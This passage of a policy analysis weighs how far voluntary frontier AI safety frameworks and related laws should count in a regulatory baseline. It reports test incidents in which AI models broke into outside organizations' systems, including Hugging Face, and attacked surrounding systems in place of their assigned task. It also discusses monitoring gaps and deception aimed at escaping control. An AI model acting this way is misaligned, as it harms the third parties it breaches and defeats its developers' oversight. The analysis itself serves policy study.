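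They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose, based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version.

The review was fairly brief and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions, which makes the criticism more credible. Access to evidence was more of a problem with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. A government analyst without the same access would have to take METR's conclusions largely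 on trust.

For a baseline, the reason for the low risk matters more than the rating. If models are too weak to do much damage, the harm at stake is small whether or not the framework works. The rating then provides almost no evidence about whether the framework is effective or how much credit it should get, just as the years without a nuclear accident did not show whether plants were maintaining their accident guidelines.

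Suppose that without safeguards, today's models would cause an average of $1 billion of harm a year, and the models of 2029 would cause $100 billion. If safeguards stop 90% of the harm, today's risk is $0.1 billion a year, and if they stop none, it is $1 billion. An observer might call both low. In 2029, the same two cases would give $10 billion and $100 billion. An analyst who mistook weak models for strong safeguards would therefore underestimate the harm a rule could prevent that year by $90 billion.

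METR's finding doesn't show that the safeguards fail, either. Testing them directly, ideally against models or people skilled enough to defeat them, gives better evidence. Anthropic has done some of this. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026, almost three months early, the company met a goal of building an internal system at least as good as outside bounty hunters at finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons classifiers. Anthropic graded the result itself, and the result doesn't show that the weaknesses such a system finds have been fixed. But a test like this could reveal a weak safeguard before a model is capable enough for the weakness to matter.

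## OpenAI and Google DeepMind: safeguards that depend on competitors

OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another company releases an equally dangerous AI model with weaker ones. Google can accept more risk from a model if competitors' models are similarly capable and poorly protected. Like Anthropic's appendix on competitors, these clauses make one company's promise depend on another's conduct, so an analyst has to allow for several promises failing together. Neither OpenAI nor Google appears to have announced that it lowered a safeguard for this reason.

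### How OpenAI's framework changed

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) rated each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical, both before and after safeguards. In April 2025 OpenAI replaced it with version 2, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which has only two levels, High and Critical. A model with High capability makes an existing route to severe harm much easier, for example by helping someone with basic technical training make a known biological weapon. A model with Critical capability creates a new route to severe harm. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

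| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks tracked | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; model autonomy | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological weapons; AI self-improvement |
| Condition for release | Risk after safeguards is medium or below | At High, safeguards "sufficiently minimize" severe risk |
| Condition for further development | Risk after safeguards is high or below | At Critical, OpenAI halts until it has specified adequate safeguards |
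| Outside checks | Independent audits, as often as OpenAI decides | Outside testing if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and good testers are available |
| Emergency drills | At least yearly, as a recommendation | Deprioritized |
| Competitors | No provision | OpenAI may lower its safeguards |

OpenAI used to measure the risk remaining after safeguards by rerunning its capability tests on the protected model, but it came to see this approach as flawed. A model might refuse every request in such a test and still help a user who finds a way around its refusals. OpenAI now assesses each safeguard separately, which makes more sense, but it does not say how small a risk must be to count as sufficiently minimized. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found the new structure more sensible overall but concluded that without a stated level of assurance, the document "isn't much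 of a commitment".

OpenAI also lowered some of its thresholds and raised others. In 2023 a model had critical cyber capability if it could find and exploit unknown flaws in all software projects without human help. Now it needs to do this only in "many hardened real-world critical systems", so OpenAI's strictest requirements apply sooner. For weapons, the 2023 critical level included helping anyone make a known weapon, and version 2 has nothing equivalent at that level. For AI research, the critical level used to mean that a model could do the research fully autonomously, for example by finding a way to double computing efficiency. That level now requires a superhuman research agent, or several months of progress at five times the 2024 pace.

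OpenAI loosened its Preparedness Framework most clearly by dropping persuasion. It argued that persuasion didn't meet its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, agreed that society had to respond but did not think this relieved OpenAI of responsibility. He pointed to the old critical threshold, a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. His reply is strong because such a model could plausibly cause damage on the scale OpenAI describes.

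In May 2026 OpenAI brought the subject back as "harmful manipulation" in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with laws in California and the European Union. OpenAI calls its approach there exploratory and sets no measurable levels. An analyst who read only version 2 would miss this category, but it adds little measurable protection.

Version 2 appears to be the latest published version of the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would revise the framework, but its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) still uses the same three categories and two levels.

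### Google's framework

Google published its first framework in May 2024 and has revised it three times. Version 2.0, released in February 2025, added measures against models that might deceive people to escape their control, according to Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025). Version 3.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, released that September, still included only illustrative thresholds for this risk and did not specify an acceptable level of risk.

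The current version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is 3.1, from April. The table lists its main thresholds and the protection against theft that Google recommends for each. The numbers follow RAND's scale of security levels, and "2+" adds defences against insiders and well-resourced attackers who don't work for a state.

| Risk | The model can or does | Security level |
|---|---|---|
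| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Help people with low to medium resources enough to add severe expected harm | 2+ |
| Cyberattacks | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add severe expected harm | 2+ |
| Manipulation (exploratory) | Substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings | 2+ |
| Faster AI research | Speed up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates | 3 |
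| Automated AI research | Replace any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost | 4 |

When a model reaches one of these thresholds, Google must write a safety case, an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before releasing the model to the public. For the two AI research thresholds, it must also write one before risky uses inside the company. Unlike OpenAI, Google does not promise to halt development at any threshold.

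Version 3.1 mostly strengthened the framework. Google raised the security level for the three kinds of misuse, added lower thresholds for weapons and for models that could evade oversight, and stated when it would accept the risk from such models. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, called it an improvement overall but the new governance section thin, and noted that the framework still relies on Google's own judgment.

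### The competitor clauses

OpenAI's clause applies if another developer builds or releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI then "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require in that capability area". It must rigorously confirm the facts and meet three conditions:

- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
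- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer" and shares information to support this.

OpenAI's reason is that its safeguards can do less to reduce total risk once someone else offers a dangerous capability without protection. This is a good argument about misuse, since a criminal refused by one company can go to another, but a poor one about a model that acts against its developer's intentions, because a competitor's carelessness does not make OpenAI's own model any safer.

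The conditions are also weaker than they look. The minimum depends on the other developer's safeguards. If that company has almost none, OpenAI needs only slightly more. A change can also seem harmless when OpenAI makes it but become dangerous later. Suppose a competitor's unprotected model already enables $10 billion of harm a year, and relaxing OpenAI's safeguards would add $0.2 billion. If the competitor then adds safeguards, attackers can switch to OpenAI's model and still do most of the harm. OpenAI does not promise to restore its old safeguards if that happens.

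Measuring the added risk is difficult. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still don't systematically compare a model with what is already available. OpenAI would have to establish how well a competitor's safeguards work, but it lacks the access to them that it has to its own.

*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) argues more broadly that the framework lets OpenAI's chief executive release dangerous models unilaterally, especially if other developers do so. The chief executive can decide without the company's safety advisory group, but this was already true under the 2023 version, and in both versions the board of directors can reverse the decision. The criticism is fairer about the conditions in the competitor clause, because OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them, and outsiders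 can easily check only whether it made a public statement.

Google writes that some of its measures would effectively protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". It recommends security level 4 for a model that can automate AI research, but stresses that the whole field must adopt that level. An analyst should treat this as advice to the industry, not as a promise that Google will reach level 4 alone.

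Google can also take competitors into account more easily than OpenAI can. When it assesses the risk of misuse, it may consider whether other public models are as capable and have weaker safeguards. It may accept a lower level of security than it recommends if its protection matches that of similar models, whereas OpenAI's must be stronger than its competitor's. Google does not have to announce either decision. However, competitors' safeguards are not among the factors Google lists for deciding whether its measures against misaligned models are good enough, a distinction that OpenAI's clause does not make.

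### Have the companies used these clauses?

OpenAI does not appear to have made the public acknowledgement that its clause requires. It had an obvious occasion to do so in August 2026, when it concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its upcoming model Astra, but it slowed development instead. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical threshold and argued that the company's own safeguards were enough for release, without appealing to weaker protection elsewhere.

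This is some evidence that OpenAI will keep its promises even when doing so puts it at a disadvantage. But OpenAI may not have been able to use the clause, since it is unclear whether any competitor had a comparable model with weaker safeguards. OpenAI was also under close scrutiny at the time, because another of its models had recently broken into a different company's systems.

It is less clear that OpenAI followed its rule for Critical models exactly. Version 2 calls for a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced stricter controls and a pause only for the work on Astra that did not yet meet them. That is defensible if the new controls counted as the required safeguards, and OpenAI acted before it was sure that Astra had crossed the threshold. But version 2 does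 not define adequate safeguards, so an outsider cannot tell whether the controls were strict enough. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported two weeks before the confirmation that the rewrite was still in progress.

Apart from the formal clause, OpenAI's safety advisory group considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" whenever it decides whether safeguards are sufficient, and it can do so without meeting any of the clause's three conditions. A competitor with weak safeguards could therefore make OpenAI's ordinary standard easier to meet without a public statement. The same is true of Google, so the lack of announcements is weak evidence that competitors' conduct has not influenced either company.

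### Promises that fail together

The simplest way to estimate whether several promises will all last is to multiply their chances. If three companies each have a 90% chance of keeping a promise, the chance that all three keep it is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, and the chance that all three drop it is 0.1%. This calculation assumes that the companies' decisions are independent, which is hard to believe given the competitor clauses.

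The table shows what happens when one company dropping its promise can lead others to drop theirs. In the first three rows, each company has a 10% chance of dropping its promise for its own reasons. In the last row, each company's 90% chance of keeping its promise already includes the influence of competitors, and the companies either all keep their promises or all drop them.

| Assumption | All three last | None lasts | Each company's chance | Average number that last |
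|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures are independent | 73% | 0.1% | 90% | 2.7 |
| Each failure has a 50% chance of causing each remaining promise to fail | 73% | 14% | 79% | 2.4 |
| One failure always causes the others | 73% | 27% | 73% | 2.2 |
| All stand or fall together, with 90% as the overall chance | 90% | 10% | 90% | 2.7 |

An analyst therefore has to know what the 90% covers. If it covers only a company's own reasons for leaving, competitors can lower each company's chance of keeping its promises to as little as 73%. If it already includes the effect of competitors, the average stays the same, but the chance of losing all the promises at once is 100 times what it would be if companies dropped them independently.

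The relevant column depends on the type of harm. If attackers can switch freely between equally capable models, they need only one unprotected model, so protection against misuse depends on all three promises lasting. A failure that spreads to the other companies adds little harm, because attackers already have a model they can use. If the danger is that a company's own model escapes its control, each promise that lasts still protects people, so the average number of lasting promises is the better guide.

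When one company's failure can spread to others, a rule can also affect companies it does not cover. Suppose a law binds one of the three companies, so that its safeguards certainly last. If failures are independent, the other two still each have a 90% chance of keeping theirs. If one failure always causes the others, their chances rise from 73% to 81%, because one possible trigger is gone. More than a third of the increase in kept promises would then come from the two unbound companies.

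It is uncertain how strongly real promises depend on one another. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and two months later Google published a framework that was stronger in most respects. This counts against the idea that one failure always causes the rest, although OpenAI's clause is triggered by what a competitor builds or releases, not by a change in the competitor's policy. A freely downloadable model with dangerous capabilities would be a more serious test. Users can modify such a model and weaken its protections, so a single release could give OpenAI and Google a reason to relax their safeguards at the same time. The middle case is more plausible than either extreme, but there is no good evidence for any particular figure.

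The companies also face the same markets, governments and technical surprises. These could cause their promises to fail at the same time even without competitor clauses, or lead the companies to strengthen them together after a serious accident.

### Following a framework while its safeguards fail

In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model that was taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not monitored every run in which a model could use tools.

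That gap did not clearly breach OpenAI's framework. For a model with High cyber capability, version 2 requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale use inside the company, but it lists monitoring only as an example. OpenAI may have broken another requirement, but a company could have followed this one exactly and still had the same accident. An analyst who set adherence at 1 would still have to check whether the promised safeguards covered the places where harm could occur.

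OpenAI later reported that the safeguards on its public products would probably have prevented the break-in. If so, it had effective safeguards but did not apply them during testing, which is a failure of coverage in the credit formula. Good protection around released models does not show that the whole framework works, because a model can do damage before its release.

After the incident, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, isolated its research systems more strictly and extended its monitoring. It also built a test based on the incident to see whether a model would attack surrounding systems instead of doing its assigned task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, attempted such attacks in 56% of runs without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. This result shows improvement on a known problem, but it is weaker evidence about failures that OpenAI has not yet seen.

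The new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. By the nuclear regulator's reasoning, a recurring expense like this makes a voluntary measure less likely to last, particularly if competitors don't pay it.

Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed tests in which their models got into real organizations' systems, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Companies that test similar models in similar ways can overlook the same weakness. An analyst who treats their safeguards as independent will underestimate the chance that several fail at once, even if every company keeps its promises.

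## Laws and the White House accord that make frameworks partly binding

Since January 2026, California has required the largest frontier developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. New York will do the same from January 2027, and the European Union imposes similar duties with much larger fines. An analyst should therefore count part of each framework in the no-rule baseline as compliance with other laws rather than voluntary action. Much of the content is still voluntary because the two state laws let a company rewrite its framework.

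### California's SB 53

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes it as the first state law specifically about frontier AI safety and transparency. The legislature acknowledged in the text (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) that major developers had already made frameworks "an industry best practice". It acted because some of them were reporting too little or inconsistently.

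The main duties fall on "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The count of operations includes later fine-tuning.

This threshold measures the size of the training run, not what the model can do. If better methods let a company build an equally dangerous model with a fifth of the computing power, that model could fall outside the law even though the company's larger models are covered. An analyst should therefore check coverage model by model. From January 2027 a state department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, but it cannot change them itself.

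A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes how it "approaches" ten topics. The topics include setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applying safeguards, using outside assessors, protecting model weights and managing the risks of using models internally. The law does not set the thresholds or a minimum strength for the safeguards. On a plain reading, a company could meet the requirement on outside assessors by explaining that it rarely uses any.

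The disclosure rules are firmer. A large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results by the time it releases a new frontier model. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro came weeks late, which would break this rule today if the model were above the threshold. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of risk from internal use, normally every three months. Williams and Freund think that Anthropic's new risk reports contain broadly what these summaries and similar EU reports require. Only what Anthropic does beyond those requirements, such as making its reports public, should count as voluntary.

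Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow and mostly covers incidents that kill or injure people, or single events that cause more than $1 billion of damage. The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face would probably qualify only if OpenAI's model had deceived OpenAI to get around the company's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

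In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to broaden its AI safety law by requiring that models be monitored during training and testing for conduct that could breach another organization's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The following month it endorsed four more California bills, including one to mandate independent risk assessments, Nair reported for Forkast. Any of these bills that the governor signed also belong in the baseline.

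California's Attorney General enforces SB 53 through civil penalties. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) also protects employees who report violations and requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. These measures may matter more than the fines, since outsiders can rarely tell whether a company is following its framework. Incident reports submitted under the law are exempt from public records requests, but state officials may share them with the federal government, so a federal analyst could ask for evidence unavailable to the public.

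### A company must follow its framework but can rewrite it

SB 53 supports adherence much more than persistence. If a large developer makes a material change to its framework, it has to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. It doesn't need anyone's approval, and the law sets no standard for the justification.

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect. The law did not prevent this, and a company that expects to miss a requirement in its own framework can still relax that requirement first.

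Making a promise binding could even lead companies to weaken it sooner. Breaking it can now bring a fine as well as bad publicity, while weakening it brings only bad publicity. Suppose adherence is 0.7 and persistence is 0.6, for a credit of 0.42. If the law raises adherence to 0.95 and persistence stays the same, the credit rises to 0.57. But if companies respond by trimming their promises and persistence falls to 0.45, the credit is 0.43, almost the same as without the law. Having to publish a justification discourages companies from weakening their promises, because it draws attention to the change. There isn't yet enough evidence to say which effect is stronger.

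The analyst also has to know which document the law covers. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties, and OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework for the same purpose. If those are the documents SB 53 requires the companies to follow, the more ambitious promises in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy or OpenAI's Preparedness Framework may remain voluntary. SB 53 does forbid materially misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, so Anthropic could not falsely claim to be following its policy, but it could openly stop following it. The safest approach is to compare the two documents and treat only what is in the compliance framework as law.

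### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and its final amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendments brought the act close to California's law. They replaced a computing-cost threshold with California's $500 million revenue test and reduced the penalties, as National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) explains. From 1 January 2027, large developers will have to publish frameworks, follow them and report safety incidents, according to a summary by the law firm Davis Polk.

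This adds little protection where a company already complies in California, but it provides a second enforcer, which would matter if California stopped enforcing its law or a court struck it down.

The bigger difference is that New York's financial regulator will have broad power to make rules under the act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). If that power covers what frameworks must contain, the regulator could set minimum safeguards that a company could not remove by editing its own framework. An analyst shouldn't count such rules in the baseline until the regulator issues them.

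### The EU AI Act

The EU's duties for developers of general-purpose AI models began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Developers of the most capable models have extra duties and must have a policy like OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice explains these duties in more detail. Companies can use the code to show that they comply, or they can show it another way.

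Unlike the two state laws, the AI Act includes a duty to reduce risk regardless of what a company wrote in its framework. A company that removed an important safeguard could therefore breach the Act even if it followed its revised framework. This is some reason to expect commitments to persist, but the duty is general, and a company and the Commission may disagree about how much safety it requires.

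| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can authorities enforce it? | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Since August 2026 |
| Does it fix how strong safeguards must be? | No | Not yet | Only through a general duty to reduce risk |
| Can a company weaken its framework? | Yes, if it publishes its reasons | Yes, on similar terms | Only if it still reduces risk enough |
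| Largest fine | $1 million for a first violation | $1 million for a first violation | 3% of yearly sales |

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* discusses the state fines, which are small for companies of this size. Suppose a developer with $20 billion in sales could save $50 million by skipping a safeguard. A $1 million fine would not deter it, even if the fine were certain. A 10% chance of the maximum EU fine of $600 million might, because the expected cost is $60 million. Bad publicity and repeated violations would raise the cost in the United States, but an analyst who assumes full compliance with the state laws is assuming that developers would comply mostly for reasons other than the fines.

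A US analyst also has to ask how much of the EU's protection reaches Americans. A company that uses the same safeguards everywhere protects Americans as well as Europeans. The Act should count for less in a US baseline if the company can switch off a safeguard outside Europe or keep a model off the European market.

### Enforcement so far

Neither California nor the EU appears to have penalised a frontier developer under these laws. In February 2026, the Midas Project made the first public accusation under SB 53, claiming that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). It added that, on its reading, the ability to work autonomously for long periods would have triggered the safeguards against misalignment, and that its tests had not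 shown this ability.

The Midas Project answered that OpenAI could not rule out the ability, because an earlier and weaker model already led benchmarks for autonomous work. It also thought OpenAI should have fixed any ambiguity before the release. The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating, and no public finding appears to have followed, so the breach remains an allegation.

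If a court accepted OpenAI's reading, companies would have a reason to write their frameworks vaguely. The law could also discourage caution. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached its High threshold for cybersecurity but applied the rating as a precaution. If a precautionary rating exposes a company to legal claims, other companies may wait for proof before applying one.

Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the possible violation embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. In his description, a company picks its own plan, changes it when needed and doesn't lie about it. This slightly understates the law's rules on disclosure and incidents, but it is accurate about safeguards.

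The argument resumed in July after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, reports that several experts said the models appeared to have reached the Critical threshold, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development. Johnston agreed but conceded that the wording was open to dispute, because the threshold refers to security flaws "of all severity levels". The article describes the Preparedness Framework as a voluntary commitment. OpenAI did choose the framework's content voluntarily, but whether following it was also voluntary depends on whether it still counted as OpenAI's framework under SB 53. OpenAI had published its separate compliance document two months earlier.

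The EU's first test concerns the same break-in and a similar case in which an Anthropic model got into three outside organizations. In October the Commission's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic questions about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient.

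Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission said only that it was still assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The companies may have a good defence, because the AI Act exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources thought they could still count as failures to assess risk, but lawyers dispute this (Constantin 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The answer matters for the baseline because, if the exemption covers testing, safeguards at that stage are voluntary under EU law. Until the Commission or a court settles the question, an analyst should calculate the baseline both with and without an exemption for testing.

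### Federal attempts to override the state laws

President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order does not cancel any state law by itself. In March 2026 the White House gave Congress a list of legislative priorities that included overriding state laws. *Takeaways from the White House's Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, by Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, found the list short on detail. Congress does not appear to have since passed a law that displaces SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

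The analyst should therefore keep both laws in the baseline but not assume they will last for the whole period of the analysis. If the laws would prevent $4 billion of harm and there is a 25% chance that Congress will remove them without a replacement, the expected harm prevented is $3 billion.

A federal rule could itself displace the state laws. The baseline would still include those laws, because they would remain in force without the rule, but the forecast with the rule would exclude them. If the rule prevented $3 billion of harm and the state laws would have prevented $4 billion, the rule would make the public $1 billion worse off. An analyst who left the state laws out of the baseline would instead report a $3 billion benefit.

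Duplication also affects costs. California can let developers satisfy its incident reporting duty by meeting an equivalent federal standard. If it did, a federal reporting rule would mostly replace paperwork that companies already do.

### The White House accord

President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is his administration's term for AI in general. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the companies as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Reports from December name SpaceX instead of xAI; Elon Musk runs both. Neither list includes Microsoft or Amazon, which have published safety frameworks, or any Chinese developer.

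Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes four layers of control that each company promised. The first is to monitor models during training and use, including for attempts to hack other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator checks it independently, and a committee of independent board members oversees them all. If companies carried this out well, it would fill gaps in the state laws. For example, SB 53 does not clearly require OpenAI to monitor every test run, which it had not done before the Hugging Face break-in.

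The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on the schedule below, taken from Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | An in-house team that watches over the safety of its models |
| End of December 2026 | An outside auditor under contract |
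| End of December 2026 | A public plan, with dates, for technical controls |
| End of January 2027 | Minimum standards of its own for those controls |
| End of January 2027 | A compliance review by independent board members, if possible |

The last item is only an aim, and Stan points out that the auditors have no date for finishing their work. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a company faces no penalty for missing a deadline. The administration could respond by seeking a law, since the signatories wrote that codifying the steps over time might make sense. A covered developer that falsely claimed to have an auditor might also breach SB 53's ban on misleading statements, but one that admitted it had none would not.

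Under the nuclear regulator's factor for unfinished initiatives, the accord is nearly the opposite of the 2016 braking commitment. The carmakers had a precise test and a distant deadline, while the AI companies have deadlines within weeks but each sets its own internal standards. The schedule also does not specify what an auditor must be able to see or publish. The accord is still more concrete than the 2023 White House commitments, which had no later deadlines and no one to check them.

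By February 2027 an analyst should be able to tell whether the companies have hired auditors and announced roadmaps. If they have, the analyst could count these safeguards as present, but could not yet assume that they work. An auditor with full access to a company's monitoring records could find the kind of gap that led to the Hugging Face break-in, while one who reviews only written procedures probably could not. An analyst who has to finish sooner could follow the nuclear regulator and calculate the result twice, once with no credit for the safeguards and once with full credit.

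Whether companies will keep following the accord is harder to judge. After hiring an auditor, they would have to keep paying for audits and fixing the problems found. The accord is also closely tied to one president, and a ten-year analysis starting in 2027 would extend well beyond his term.

A company could strengthen its promise by writing the audits into the framework SB 53 requires it to follow. California could then fine it for skipping an audit, at least until the company revised the framework again.

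## Calculating the credit for a federal rule on frontier AI

Suppose a federal agency proposes a rule that would make frontier developers apply specified safeguards and pay outsiders to check them. Companies have already promised many of those safeguards in their frameworks, and six have agreed to hire outside auditors under the White House accord. The rule's effect depends on how much of this they would do without it. With the invented figures used below, the rule produces a net benefit of $3 billion a year if the promises get no credit in the baseline, and a net loss of $0.2 billion a year if they get full credit.

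### The terms of the calculation

For this rule, the analyst can calculate the credit, c, as:

c = coverage × adherence × persistence

For automatic braking, keeping coverage separate from the credit was convenient because the promise covered a known share of cars. For frontier AI, the promised protection means what the safeguards would achieve if every frontier developer had promised them, so the credit must account for developers that promised nothing.

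The analyst estimates effectiveness separately from the credit because it affects benefits but not costs. A company may run a filter exactly as it promised and still miss most attacks. If the analyst lowered the credit because of those misses, the baseline would also leave out part of the filter's cost, which the company pays whether or not the filter works.

The US Fish and Wildlife Service also separates these questions when it decides whether voluntary conservation plans make legal protection for a species unnecessary. Its 2003 policy, printed in the Federal Register, has nine criteria for whether people will carry out a plan and six for whether the plan will work.

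Different kinds of evidence about AI companies lower different terms.

| Evidence | What to lower | Mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| A developer has signed nothing and published no framework | Coverage | Counting companies instead of their share of the risk |
| A company released a model without a test it had promised | Adherence | Assuming that companies with no reported lapses had none |
| A company rewrote a promise to require less | Persistence, and the protection promised if the new text offers less | Lowering adherence as well |
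| A promised safeguard failed when someone attacked it | Effectiveness | Lowering the credit |

Anthropic's old promise to pause, for example, no longer counts as promised protection, and its withdrawal lowers the persistence of the promises that remain.

A small yearly chance of withdrawal compounds over time. A promise with a 10% chance of being dropped each year has an average persistence of about 0.59 over a ten-year analysis, and one with a 5% chance has an average of about 0.76.

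### The nuclear regulator's four factors applied to AI

The NRC wrote its four factors for voluntary programmes at nuclear plants, but an analyst can apply them to AI frameworks with little change.

A company that has already built its filters and secured its data centres saves little by abandoning them, but testing each new model, monitoring agents and hiring auditors cost money every year. A promise to delay a release costs nothing until the company has to keep it, and then it may cost more than all the other safeguards. Anthropic's conduct fits this pattern, since it kept its existing weapons safeguards and dropped its promise to pause.

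**Written commitments.** Frameworks are public documents, and California's law supports adherence to them but does little for persistence.

**Standard practice.** Most leading developers publish a framework and test major models for dangerous capabilities. Both practices deserve more credit than outside audits of whole safety programmes, which are much newer. Coverage already accounts for companies without a framework, so the analyst shouldn't count them again here.

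The accord's audits are due to start soon but are still loosely defined, so an analyst should give them little credit until the companies publish more details about them.

The Fish and Wildlife Service also wants at least a year of funding in place and documents showing a commitment to obtain the rest, and it treats past success in getting funds as useful evidence. An AI company could similarly show an analyst its budget and staffing for each safeguard, which would be better evidence that the safeguard will last than another statement of intent.

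The table applies these factors to three groups of measures. All the numbers are invented, including each group's share of the protection.

| Promised measures | Share of protection | Coverage | Adherence | Persistence | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters and security already in use | 40% | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.73 |
| Testing and monitoring | 40% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.43 |
| Delaying unsafe models | 20% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.05 |

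The overall credit, weighted by protection, is about 0.47. A single score for the whole framework would hide the difference between a filter that is already running and a delay that may never happen.

### A worked example

This example also uses invented figures, chosen so that the credit affects the result. Without safeguards, there is a 0.10% chance each year of an AI catastrophe that would cost $10 trillion, so the expected loss is $10 billion a year. The promised safeguards would cut the risk by 50% if every developer carried them out, and the rule would cut it by 60%. The rule's measures cost $3 billion a year, including $1.8 billion for the promised safeguards.

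| Credit | Harm the rule prevents | Cost the rule adds | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $6bn | $3bn | +$3bn |
| Half | $3.5bn | $2.1bn | +$1.4bn |
| Full | $1bn | $1.2bn | −$0.2bn |

At half credit, companies would prevent $2.5 billion of harm without the rule and spend $0.9 billion doing so. The analyst subtracts the first amount from the rule's benefits and the second from its costs. In billions of dollars, the general formula is:

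net benefit = 3 − 3.2c

The 3.2 is the $5 billion of harm the promises would prevent at full credit, minus the $1.8 billion they would cost. The net benefit reaches zero at a credit of about 0.94.

Because no credit and full credit give opposite answers, the NRC's procedure calls for an estimate, which only has to show whether the credit is above or below 0.94. For the credit to reach 0.94, even if every developer made the promises and followed them perfectly while they were in force, the chance of a developer dropping them could be no more than about 1.2% a year over ten years. Anthropic's promise to pause lasted 29 months. With these figures, the rule would fail only under very optimistic assumptions about how long the promises last.

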